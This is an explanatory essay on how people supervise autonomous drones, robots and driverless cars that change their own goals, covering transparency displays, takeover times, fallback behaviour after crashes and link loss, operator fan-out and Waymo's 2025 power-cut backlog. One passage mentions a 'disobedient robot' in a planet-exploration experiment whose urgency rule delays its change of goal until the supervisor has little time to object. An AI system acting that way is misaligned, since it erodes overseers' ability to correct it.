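Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation in the 1980s, said that pilots in computerised cockpits most often asked what the system was doing, why it was doing it, and what it would do next. A transparency model from the US Army Research Laboratory covers these questions in the same order. Its first level shows the machine's current goal, plan and state. The second adds its reasons, and the third adds its predictions and how uncertain they are. For a drone that turns away from a flooded district, the first level would show "returning to base", the second "headwind, fuel low", and the third "back over the district in an hour".

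Supervisors most need to know the reasons for a change of goal when they can't see what triggered it. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated ground robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The robot works out what the soldiers are trying to do from their actions and from what it overhears, such as a shout of "incoming mortar", and then chooses a matching goal. If a patrol starts to retreat, the robot can infer a threat that it hasn't sensed and retreat too. A supervisor watching only the robot's position would see it turn round for no apparent reason.

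Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) tested four displays for this robot in *Using Agent Transparency to Support Situation Awareness of the Autonomous Squad Member*. The displays showed different amounts of the three levels. Sixty participants monitored the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. People who saw the higher levels understood the robot's situation better and trusted the robot more. The researchers detected no difference in workload.

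*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) better tests whether people can catch a machine's mistakes. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended two plans for each mission. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant used three versions of the display, which showed different amounts of information. The more the display showed, the better people were at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. They also trusted the agent more, and neither their workload nor their response time rose. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which transparency improved decisions but increased workload and slowed people down.

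Showing supervisors more of an agent's reasoning does not always help them catch its mistakes. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had people supervise a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route, some of them wrong. People who saw the agent's reasons accepted fewer bad suggestions than people who saw none, but most of that benefit disappeared when the display gave still more detail.

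So the evidence favours showing reasons, but not showing everything. It is somewhat indirect, because participants in the two studies of recommendations judged a proposal the agent presented to them, whereas a supervisor has to notice a change in the middle of a job, perhaps while monitoring other machines. The higher trust is also a benefit only if the machine is trustworthy.

The machine's software must also keep the information in a form that it can display. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) found that the software for one agent programming language deleted a task whether the agent had completed it or failed, so nobody could tell which had happened. They added a status to each task (pending, active, success or failure) and an estimate of progress, which is the number of steps done divided by the number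 in the current plan. An agent on the third of four steps is 75% done. If that step fails and the agent switches to a five-step plan, of which it has completed two steps, the estimate drops to 40%. A supervisor can see from such a drop that the plan has changed, and can check the status to see whether the agent is still pursuing the goal.

Archibald and colleagues also let designers list situations that the agent must report. In their example, a delivery drone with a faulty engine lands, parks, and must then send its coordinates to a human teammate. They exhaustively checked a small model to prove that the drone always takes on this task after parking. The proof can't cover whether the teammate reads the message.

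### A notice from the survey drone

Suppose the drone is surveying the eastern streets of the flooded district at 14:32. It burns 1% of its fuel per minute, has 31% left, needs 20% to get home against the wind, and must keep 5% in reserve. It can therefore stay for six more minutes at most. A good notice might look like this:

| Part of the notice | What the supervisor reads |
|---|---|
| Old goal | Survey the eastern streets: 60% done, on hold |
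| New goal | Return to base and refuel |
| Trigger | Headwind. Fuel 31%, flight home needs 20%, reserve 5% |
| Expected consequence | No pictures of the eastern streets until about 15:30 |
| Time left to object | Turns back at 14:34 unless you reply. Latest safe turn: 14:38 |

She can see from the words "on hold" that the drone has only deferred the survey and will come back. The figures for the trigger let her check the drone's reasoning. If she knows that the wind has dropped, or that this drone's fuel gauge reads lower than it should, she has grounds to object. The fourth line states the consequence because people do badly when they have to work it out from the name of a mode, as the 747 pilots show.

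The last line needs both times. The drone acts on its new goal at 14:34, but she can still reverse that decision with little loss until 14:38. After that, an order to resume the survey would risk losing the drone. If the notice gave only the first time, she might think at 14:35 that it was too late to object, and she might be surprised to see the drone leave early if it gave only the second.

She also has to see the notice in time. If she looks at this drone's screen every three minutes, she may not read a silent message sent at 14:32 until 14:35, so a change like this one needs a sound or a flashing signal. Most changes don't need one, and if the drone gave the same alarm whenever it adjusted an internal goal, such as its distance from another drone, she would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

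### Advice, new goals, stops and manual control

A supervisor who objects can give the machine advice, replace its goal, stop it, or take manual control. The best choice depends on what has gone wrong. If the drone's estimate of the wind is wrong, she can correct it and let the drone decide again. If the drone has the facts right but has given the survey too low a priority, she should give it a different goal. If she can't tell what is wrong, she can order it to hover while she finds out. She should take manual control when she knows what to do and the drone can't do it, such as landing on the deck of a moving boat.

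Advice leaves the machine free to reach the same conclusion again. A replacement goal from the supervisor may not last either, because whatever triggered the change is probably still there. If she tells the drone at 14:35 to resume its survey, it may turn for home a minute later because its fuel is still falling. She has to say how long the order holds, for instance by telling the drone to survey until 14:38 and then return.

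An intervention that changes only the machine's action may fail for the same reason. Sarter and Woods asked their 20 pilots how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle switched on. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. But below 64 knots the autothrottle would have pushed the throttles forward again, because its target was still take-off thrust. Only four said they would disconnect the autothrottle, and one of them was following what he took to be standard procedure without knowing why. Some of the others argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand, but the researchers doubted that pilots who didn't expect the throttles to move would have been ready to do so.

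The pilots also had trouble when asked to leave the automatic approach mode, as they might have to if air traffic control ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to leave it, and seven knew none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button a second time would work. A supervisor under pressure is unlikely to remember which control works in which mode, so a machine that changes its goals should have a stop command that works the same way whatever it is doing.

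### How long a driver needs to take over

Switching to manual control takes the most time, because the person has to understand the situation before acting. Researchers have studied this mostly with drivers in simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers travel at 70 miles per hour in a simulated self-driving car that occasionally asked them to resume control. There was no emergency, and they could take as long as they liked. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds when free to watch the road and 6.1 seconds when busy with another task. The slowest took almost 26 seconds.

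At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 143 metres in 4.6 seconds, 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 26 seconds. If a designer allows only as much time as the median driver needs, half of all drivers will have too little.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took roughly three seconds on average to take over from an automated car. They were faster in urgent situations, when they had practised a takeover before, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or doing something else that occupied their eyes.

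These times measure only how soon a driver begins to steer or brake, and driving well takes longer. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering again. Zilberstein cites research in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015) showing that drivers must look across a bend about five to eight seconds before they reach it, or they will not slow down enough. A driver who takes control three seconds before the bend is too late to do this. A remote supervisor may need even longer, because she must first work out from video where the car is.

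Machines often change goals when the supervisor has little time to step in. Suppose a self-driving car changes its plan 300 metres before a motorway exit so that it can leave and charge. At 70 miles per hour it will reach the exit in under ten seconds. A distracted driver who needs six seconds to resume control has less than four seconds left to decide whether to take the exit. If the car had announced the new plan two kilometres earlier, she would have had more than a minute.

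This is partly a result of how some machines choose their goals. For example, the disobedient robot in the planet-exploration experiment treated sending its data as more urgent as time ran out. A rule like that delays the change of goal until the deadline is near, when the supervisor has the least time to object. The machine can give her more time by warning her when the new goal becomes almost as urgent as the old one. Some of these warnings will be unnecessary, because the drone may find its survivor or the traffic may clear.

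Zilberstein argues that a machine should not depend on people responding quickly. He calls a system strong if it plans for human help and stays in a safe state even when the person responds late or makes a mistake. A weak system is safe only if the person responds correctly and on time. For example, a car that needs its driver to steer within three seconds is weak. A strong one would slow down and keep to its lane until the driver was ready, provided that slowing down was safe.

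### Stopping and pulling over

Stopping a car can be dangerous, even though it seems like the safe default. A stationary car can block an ambulance, as one did in Austin, and another driver can run into it. Designers therefore often prefer a fallback goal of pulling over to the roadside, which requires the car to move before it stops.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her beneath it. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and switched to its programmed fallback goal of pulling over. The car then dragged her about 20 feet towards the roadside, at up to about seven miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without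 a driver, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a crash.

The fallback goal was reasonable for the crash the software had inferred. After a minor knock from the side, a car in a traffic lane at night is probably safer at the kerb. But the software adopted that goal because it had misidentified the impact, and the car moved before anyone could correct the error. Staying still for a minute would have blocked the lane, but it would have given somebody time to find out where the pedestrian was.

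A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 went differently, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue outside a school and ran across the street between two vehicles. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

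| | San Francisco, 2023 | Santa Monica, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pedestrian was after the impact | Beneath the car | Fell, then walked to the kerb |
| First response of the car | Braked and stopped | Braked and stopped |
| What led to the move to the roadside | The car's software | Directions from a remote agent |
| When the car moved | Within seconds | After the agent had called for help |

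Both cars stopped and then moved to the side of the road. In Santa Monica, an agent responded before the car moved, which would have given someone time to notice a pedestrian under it. The comparison doesn't prove that Waymo's software would have done better in San Francisco, because the child in Santa Monica was no longer in front of the car and her injuries were minor. The NTSB, whose investigation is still open, has not said what the agent could see, whether anyone checked the road around the car before it moved, or whether the car would have moved by itself if nobody had answered.

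A reasonable rule would be that a car that may have hit a person stays where it is until someone confirms that the person is clear of it. The agent would need a view of the ground beneath and beside the car, or somebody at the scene to ask. The rule needs exceptions, since a car on a level crossing or next to a fire may have to move anyway.

### When the radio link fails

All of these ways of stepping in require a connection. When a drone loses its radio link, the supervisor can't advise, redirect, stop or fly it, so she has to choose its fallback goal before take-off. The usual options are to fly home, circle or hover while waiting for the link to return, land at once, or carry on with the mission. Many small drones let the operator pick one of these in the settings.

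Each option can go wrong. A drone that flies home typically climbs to a preset height and then flies in a straight line, so it will hit a tower if the height is too low. "Home" is often where it took off, which may be open water if the operator launched it from a moving boat. Landing at once is a poor choice over a flood or a crowd. If the drone carries on, it may finish its work, but nobody can intervene if something else fails.

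Hovering gives a drone time to regain the link, but it can't hover indefinitely. Zilberstein distinguishes a live state, from which the machine can still reach its goal with human help, from a dead end, from which it can't. The Mars rover Curiosity goes into a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth to make a new plan. It can wait because it keeps itself supplied with power. A hovering drone leaves its live state when it no longer has enough fuel to fly home, so it must turn back before then, even if the link hasn't returned.

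The designer must also decide how long the link has to be down before the drone reacts. If it turns for home after two seconds, every brief dropout behind a building will interrupt the survey. If it flies on for two minutes at 15 metres per second, it will cover 1.8 kilometres with nobody able to stop it.

The fallback may fail too. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from carrying out its programmed response. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

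A supervisor who knows the fallback rule can still predict what a drone will do after it loses its radio link. Suppose the link fails at 14:00, when the drone is six kilometres from base, and its rule is to wait one minute and then fly home at 15 metres per second. It should arrive at about 14:08, or 14:11 if a headwind cuts its ground speed to 10 metres per second. She can keep the landing area and the route clear until then. If the drone hasn't appeared by 14:15, she should assume that more than the radio has failed and send someone to search along its route.

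## How many machines one person can supervise

So far the supervisor has mostly had one machine to look after. Companies want each person to supervise many, because a driverless car that needs a full-time human saves little on wages. How many machines one person can manage depends on how often each needs attention, for how long, and whether they need it at the same time.

### Fan-out

The usual estimate is fan-out, a measure that *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to deal with it. Then

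fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for ten minutes and then needs one minute of its operator's time. During those ten minutes she can attend to ten other drones for a minute each, so her fan-out, the number of drones she can supervise, is 11.

An unexpected change of goal ends the neglect time early, because the supervisor has to look at the drone to decide whether to object. If such changes halve the neglect time to five minutes, her fan-out falls to 6. Changes she doesn't need to check take none of her time, and some can lengthen the neglect time. For example, a drone that flies home to refuel at a fuel level she knows can go longer without her attention than one that has to ask first.

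Experiments have produced quite different numbers. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to simulated search robots and found that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. They suspected that this number depended heavily on the task. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 for one that could not. Fan-out is 1 divided by the share of a person's time that one machine takes, so the planning robot took about 43% of that time and the other robot about 60%. One person could therefore supervise two of the planning robots but only one of the others.

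### Waiting and regaining the picture

The formula assumes that the machines take turns. With 11 drones, the operator can keep up only if each one calls just as she finishes with the last, and real calls come irregularly. If the times between calls and the lengths of the interactions vary at random around their averages, queueing theory gives these results:

| Drones | Average neglect time | Average wait for one minute of attention |
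|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 38 seconds |
| 11 | 10 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 5.1 minutes |

In the middle row, drones wait two minutes on average even though the operator is idle 16% of the time. In the bottom row, where goal changes have halved the neglect time, each drone spends as long waiting for her as working.

Supervising several robots at once can save enough of a person's time to justify short waits for input. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes a test in which one person guided four robots at once through cluttered scenes. With a limit of 300 seconds per scene, 20 scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time one by one, but only 25 minutes in groups of four. The robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often, and the system waited 15 seconds on average for human input.

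Averages can also make a workload look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from measurements on a single robot that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. But these averages don't show how many robots might need help at once or how long they might wait.

The operator also has to remember, or work out again, what each drone was doing. Drivers who take over from a self-driving car need several seconds to do this, even though they were already in the car. If the operator needs 30 seconds to catch up before each one-minute interaction, each drone occupies her for 1.5 minutes, and her fan-out falls from 11 to 7. If goal changes have already halved the neglect time, her fan-out falls from 6 to 4.

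Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated the effect of these delays by including the time an operator spends reorienting, the time drones wait in the queue, and the time lost when she doesn't realise that a drone needs her. In their simulation, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because of needs the operator hadn't noticed. It fell by 36% even when the drones ran themselves and she dealt only with exceptions. Those reductions would lower a fan-out of 11 to three and seven drones, respectively. A machine that changes its goal without alerting the operator adds to the largest of these delays, because she can't attend to a change she doesn't know about.

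### Prompts to accept a new plan

Software that manages a team of drones can nearly always find a slightly better plan, so its designers must decide how often it should offer one. A new team plan may well give an individual drone a new goal. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested three intervals in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. People supervised a simulated team of several kinds of uncrewed vehicle, and the software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

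Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and made the team perform worse. The frequency of the prompts to replan explains only part of this result, because the operators who did badly tended to ignore the prompts and create extra work for themselves by replanning more often.

If an operator needs ten seconds to judge a plan, prompts every 120 seconds take about 8% of her time and prompts every 30 seconds take about 33%. She also has to find survivors and answer the radio, so it would make sense for the software to offer small improvements in batches and interrupt her only for something urgent.

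### Long quiet periods

Too little work causes a different problem. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that.

Supervising drones can be dull. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the participants were distracted almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, so distraction did not always ruin performance. The runner-up did nearly as well as the winner by checking the screen at regular intervals.

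That strategy works when the machine can wait for the next check. It works less well when a machine changes its goal without notice and the supervisor has only a few minutes to reverse the change. Giving her more machines would keep her busier, but also make it more likely that several need her attention at the same time.

Waymo avoids much of the boredom by having its remote assistance agents answer requests instead of watching cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. But an agent can't catch a mistake if the car doesn't send a request.

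### What seven companies told a senator

Outsiders know little about how companies staff this work. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which all run self-driving cars or lorries. His office based *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) on their answers.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can estimate neglect time or judge whether there are enough agents. Several companies called the figure confidential, and May Mobility added that the numbers could mislead because companies measure them differently. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but a regulator could remove it by defining a standard measure.

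Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents abroad. About half of them work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a serious risk because traffic rules differ. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for a team in the United States. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so keeping the work in the United States does not by itself prevent such mistakes.

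Work schedules also vary. Interiano (2026) told the senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's agents work shifts of seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. If agents' attention declines as it did for the people in Mackworth's test, May Mobility's schedule looks safer, though agents who only answer requests may tire differently from people watching a dial.

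Reported average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds for signals from Motional's cars to its agents. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Most of these agents only give advice, though Tesla's can also drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. A quarter of a second therefore matters much less than the time a car spends waiting for a free agent.

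Only Waymo gave a staffing number. It has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. In its letter to Markey, Waymo still describes the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, perhaps because dividing the number of cars by the number of agents is misleading. Some of the cars are parked or charging, and some of the agents deal with crashes and the police. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to the website Human Progress (2026), but have since relaxed the rule.

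Markey then asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance and announced that he was preparing legislation. His office expected the legislation to cover the agents' location and qualifications, the delay, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting requirement would probably help most in judging whether 70 agents are enough.

### The San Francisco power cut

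On the evening of 20 December 2025, seventy agents could not keep up with requests from Waymo's cars. A fire at an electricity substation had cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions until someone answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

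Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The filing counts stops, not cars, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

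*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stalled Waymo blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, including one call of 53 minutes. So Waymo had a backlog of calls from people as well as requests from cars. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a line that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

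Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The cars stopped and asked for confirmation, as their designers intended. The designers had added these requests as a precaution when the fleet was smaller, and they became a hazard when hundreds of cars made them at once.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

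Waymo has not published its request rates, but an example with assumed rates shows how this can happen. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 70 × 120 = 8,400 requests an hour. If each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, the requests use 36% of that capacity, and about 25 agents are busy at any moment. Because any free agent can take the next request, hardly any car has to wait. If each agent instead handled only her own 43 cars, the same number of requests, arriving at random, would wait about 17 seconds on average.

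If a power cut makes 1,000 of the cars send a request every five minutes, those cars produce 12,000 requests an hour. The other 2,000 cars still produce 2,000, for a total of 14,000. The agents can answer 8,400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 5,600 an hour, or about 93 a minute.

The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting for an answer usually doesn't send another request. If the affected cars drive for five minutes after each answer before needing another, the backlog levels off when nearly 600 cars are stopped and each answer takes a little over four minutes to arrive. Each stop would be long enough to appear in Waymo's count. If all the cars share one queue, about 130 of the stopped cars would be in places where the traffic lights work.

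The stopped cars can make delays worse. Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting and assignment of requests could cause delays to spiral beyond what a shortage of agents would explain. He notes that some of the cars in San Francisco were blocking one another. If a car receives help while the Waymo in front is still waiting, it remains stuck and may have to request help again. It would be better for agents to free the front car first, which requires software that treats the cars as a group.

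If each request takes 30 seconds, one agent can sustain a fan-out of 43 cars as long as each car asks for help less than about once every 21 minutes. This calculation works on an ordinary day, when the cars' requests are mostly unrelated. It doesn't account for a power cut, storm or faulty software update, which gives many machines a reason to ask for help, or to change their goals, at the same time.

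### More agents, fewer questions, or no service

The table applies four remedies to the same example.

| Remedy | Requests per hour | Capacity per hour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 | 8,400 | The backlog grows |
| 130 agents on duty | 14,000 | 15,600 | Sixty more people with little to do on most days |
| Affected cars ask every ten minutes | 8,000 | 8,400 | Cars make more decisions that nobody checks |
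| One answer for the whole blackout area | 3,000 | 8,400 | One mistake can affect 1,000 cars |
| Affected cars park, asking two questions each | 4,000 | 8,400 | Passengers lose their rides |

More staff would help only if they could start within minutes. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them, move work to another centre, or reduce the number of cars available to passengers. Waymo says it can also add agents as demand grows, but KQED reports that at a city hearing in March its representatives could not say how many people it had added for such surges.

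Asking fewer questions would reduce agents' work, and the cars may not need to ask all of them. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. If so, the cars could wait a few seconds before sending many of their questions to an agent. But the company should first check what happened after agents answered. If agents hardly ever told a car to stay where it was at a dark traffic signal, the question added little, but if they did so once in a hundred times, dropping it would mean that no agent could prevent those mistakes.

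Supervisors save the most work when one answer covers many cars. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* makes the same point about robot teams, where one command to several robots reduces the interaction time per robot. A one-minute command that covers ten drones takes six seconds of the operator's time per drone. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars can account for dark traffic signals and send fewer requests for help.

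An answer that a supervisor gives to many machines at once has to be true for all of them. During the San Francisco power cut, police directed traffic at some junctions, and a car that treated those as four-way stops would have been wrong. It is safer to tell the cars that the power is out and let each one keep checking for exceptions, such as an officer in the road. An operator who gives a team of drones a new goal faces the same problem, because one drone may be the only one watching a survivor.

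Suspending the service reduces demand, but the cars still have to get off the road. In San Francisco, most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. This is a reason to suspend early. In the example, most of the backlog builds up within 15 minutes, so a manager who takes 55 minutes to decide will find cars already stuck. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It could also set in advance the backlog that triggers a suspension, just as a drone's operator sets the fuel level at which it turns back.

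The remedies work best together. A shared answer removes most of the questions, a sorting system puts a car blocking an ambulance first in the queue, and suspension limits the damage if both fail. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems. Waymo did not say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses.

### Drones beyond the operator's sight

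U.S. law still limits how many drones one person can supervise more tightly than fan-out does. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, which keeps them within the pilot's line of sight. Part 107 also bars a person from piloting more than one drone at a time without a waiver.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes exceptions case by case. In November 2026 it allowed the company Skyways to fly an autonomous aircraft beyond the operator's sight, from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform in the Gulf, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026).

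A general rule for such flights, Part 108, is nearly complete. The law firm Knobbe Martens dates the proposal to 7 August 2025. The FAA sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 but did not make its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, with a deadline later that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Anyone planning to have one person fly several drones will have to check the published text for a limit.

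The proposed Part 108 would also shift responsibility for a flight from the individual pilot, who holds it under Part 107, to the operating organisation, according to AirData, a drone software company. That suits one-to-many supervision, because the organisation decides how many drones each person supervises and how many colleagues can help when the workload surges.

A fixed limit, such as ten drones per person, would be easy to enforce but would fit some jobs badly. Ten drones inspecting fields in different counties may need less of their operator's attention than five searching the same flooded district, where a single storm can force all five to return at once. A regulator could instead ask the company to show that its staff could handle such a storm. San Francisco has asked California for something similar for driverless cars, with emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises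 to test them.

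## What supervising children and learner drivers does and does not teach

People have compared learning machines to children since the study of artificial intelligence began. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested that engineers write a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He guessed this would take about as much teaching as a human child needs. Hector Muñoz-Avila, a pioneer of goal-driven autonomy, compared modern computing devices and software to adolescents. Pfitzer (2013), in *Training intelligent systems to think on their own*, paraphrases him as saying that they can now make responsible decisions without adult supervision.

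Turing came close to giving advice on supervision. He expected a teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also saw that a teacher can convey little by reward and punishment alone. Proudfoot (2017) describes the design Turing used to test such training, which had one input for "pleasure" and another for "pain". If the teacher can send only those two signals, each carries at most one yes-or-no answer, so picking out one goal from eight takes at least three signals. Turing concluded that the teacher also needs a language for giving orders.

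The comparison is attractive because parents do most of what a machine's supervisor does. They set limits, say when a child must ask permission, keep watch, step in and allow more freedom later. Researchers have also measured how well some of these practices work, so a supervisor can check the evidence for a practice before borrowing it.

### More help after failure, less after success

In 1978 David Wood and two colleagues published an experiment in which tutors taught 32 young children to assemble a difficult wooden construction. With one group, the tutor gave more help whenever a child failed and less whenever a child succeeded, which psychologists call contingent instruction. The other groups got demonstrations, spoken instructions, or a mixture of the two. Contingent instruction appeared to work far better, with effects that Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* gives as 3.25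 to 5.69 standard deviations. Even the smallest of these would put the average child in the contingent group ahead of about 99.9% of the children in a comparison group, which is hard to believe of any teaching method, and each group had only eight children.

Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and found no benefit. Their tutors followed the instructions about as closely as the original tutors had (68.9% of the time, against 70%). According to Hendrick, the three comparison groups also performed much as they had in 1978. Only the contingent group differed. The eight children in the original contingent group had attempted the task far more often than the children in the new study, so they may simply have been keener.

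In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit argues that whether tailored help works depends on its timing and dosage, which a simple rule can't capture. Wood himself came to doubt that anyone could say in advance how long to let a learner struggle. A tutor must also decide what counts as failure. Some of the children in the new study were shy and slow to start, and it wasn't clear whether a child who had not begun had failed.

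A drone's supervisor might be tempted by the same rule, giving the drone a little more freedom after each success and a little less after each failure. Suppose more freedom makes failure more likely, and every adjustment is the same size. The drone's freedom then keeps growing until failures are as common as successes, and settles where it fails about half the time. That may suit a child with a puzzle, who learns little from a task that is always easy, but nobody would accept it for a drone. If each failure removes *k* times as much freedom as a success adds, the failure rate *q* settles where

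(1 − q) × 1 = q × k, so q = 1 / (k + 1)

A supervisor who borrows the rule of giving more freedom after each success and less after each failure has to make the reductions much larger than the increases. To keep a drone's failures down to one in 1,000, a single failure must reduce its freedom by as much as 999 successes increased it.

The learning version of ARTUE, the naval agent that learned its rules for choosing goals by questioning an expert, is a partial test of such teaching on a machine. The expert's help also faded, but the agent controlled the fading, because it was more likely to ask a question the less a situation resembled the closest one in its memory. In the iceberg scenario, about ten of its eleven questions came in the first ten of 30 training trials. In the submarine hunt, its questions were spread more evenly, and Powell and colleagues left the reason for later work.

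Sometimes the agent asked the expert which goal to adopt. At other times it asked the expert to confirm a general rule it had drawn from at least three similar cases. After each trial, the expert could also ask the agent to list its decisions and then correct them. In one example, the agent has learned to go back to delivering cargo once a storm has passed. It does so even though a nearby ship is asking for help, because it doesn't recognise the request as an important difference. The expert can correct this only by reviewing the agent's decisions afterwards.

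Powell and colleagues varied how often the expert noticed a mistake: always, 60% of the time, 20% of the time or never. The agent learned more slowly with less criticism, but its eventual performance did not suffer badly unless the criticism stopped altogether. So a busy supervisor who catches one mistake in five may still help a lot. But she would be less reliable than their expert, a program that always knew the right goal. The researchers also didn't compare ways of teaching, so their experiment doesn't show whether contingent help works on machines. Wood and Wood did put the theory into software in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, but their machine was the tutor, and its 42 pupils were teenagers learning algebra.

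### Attention, proximity and continuity

Research on children's injuries is more useful, partly because it divides supervision into measurable parts. Morrongiello and Schell (2010), in *Child Injury*, describe attention (how much the adult watches and listens), proximity (whether the child is within arm's reach) and continuity (whether the adult does this constantly, now and then, or not at all). One study they report compared injured children with children of the same age and sex who had come to the same hospital because they were ill. The injured children had been supervised significantly less when they got hurt than the ill children had been when they last did the same activity.

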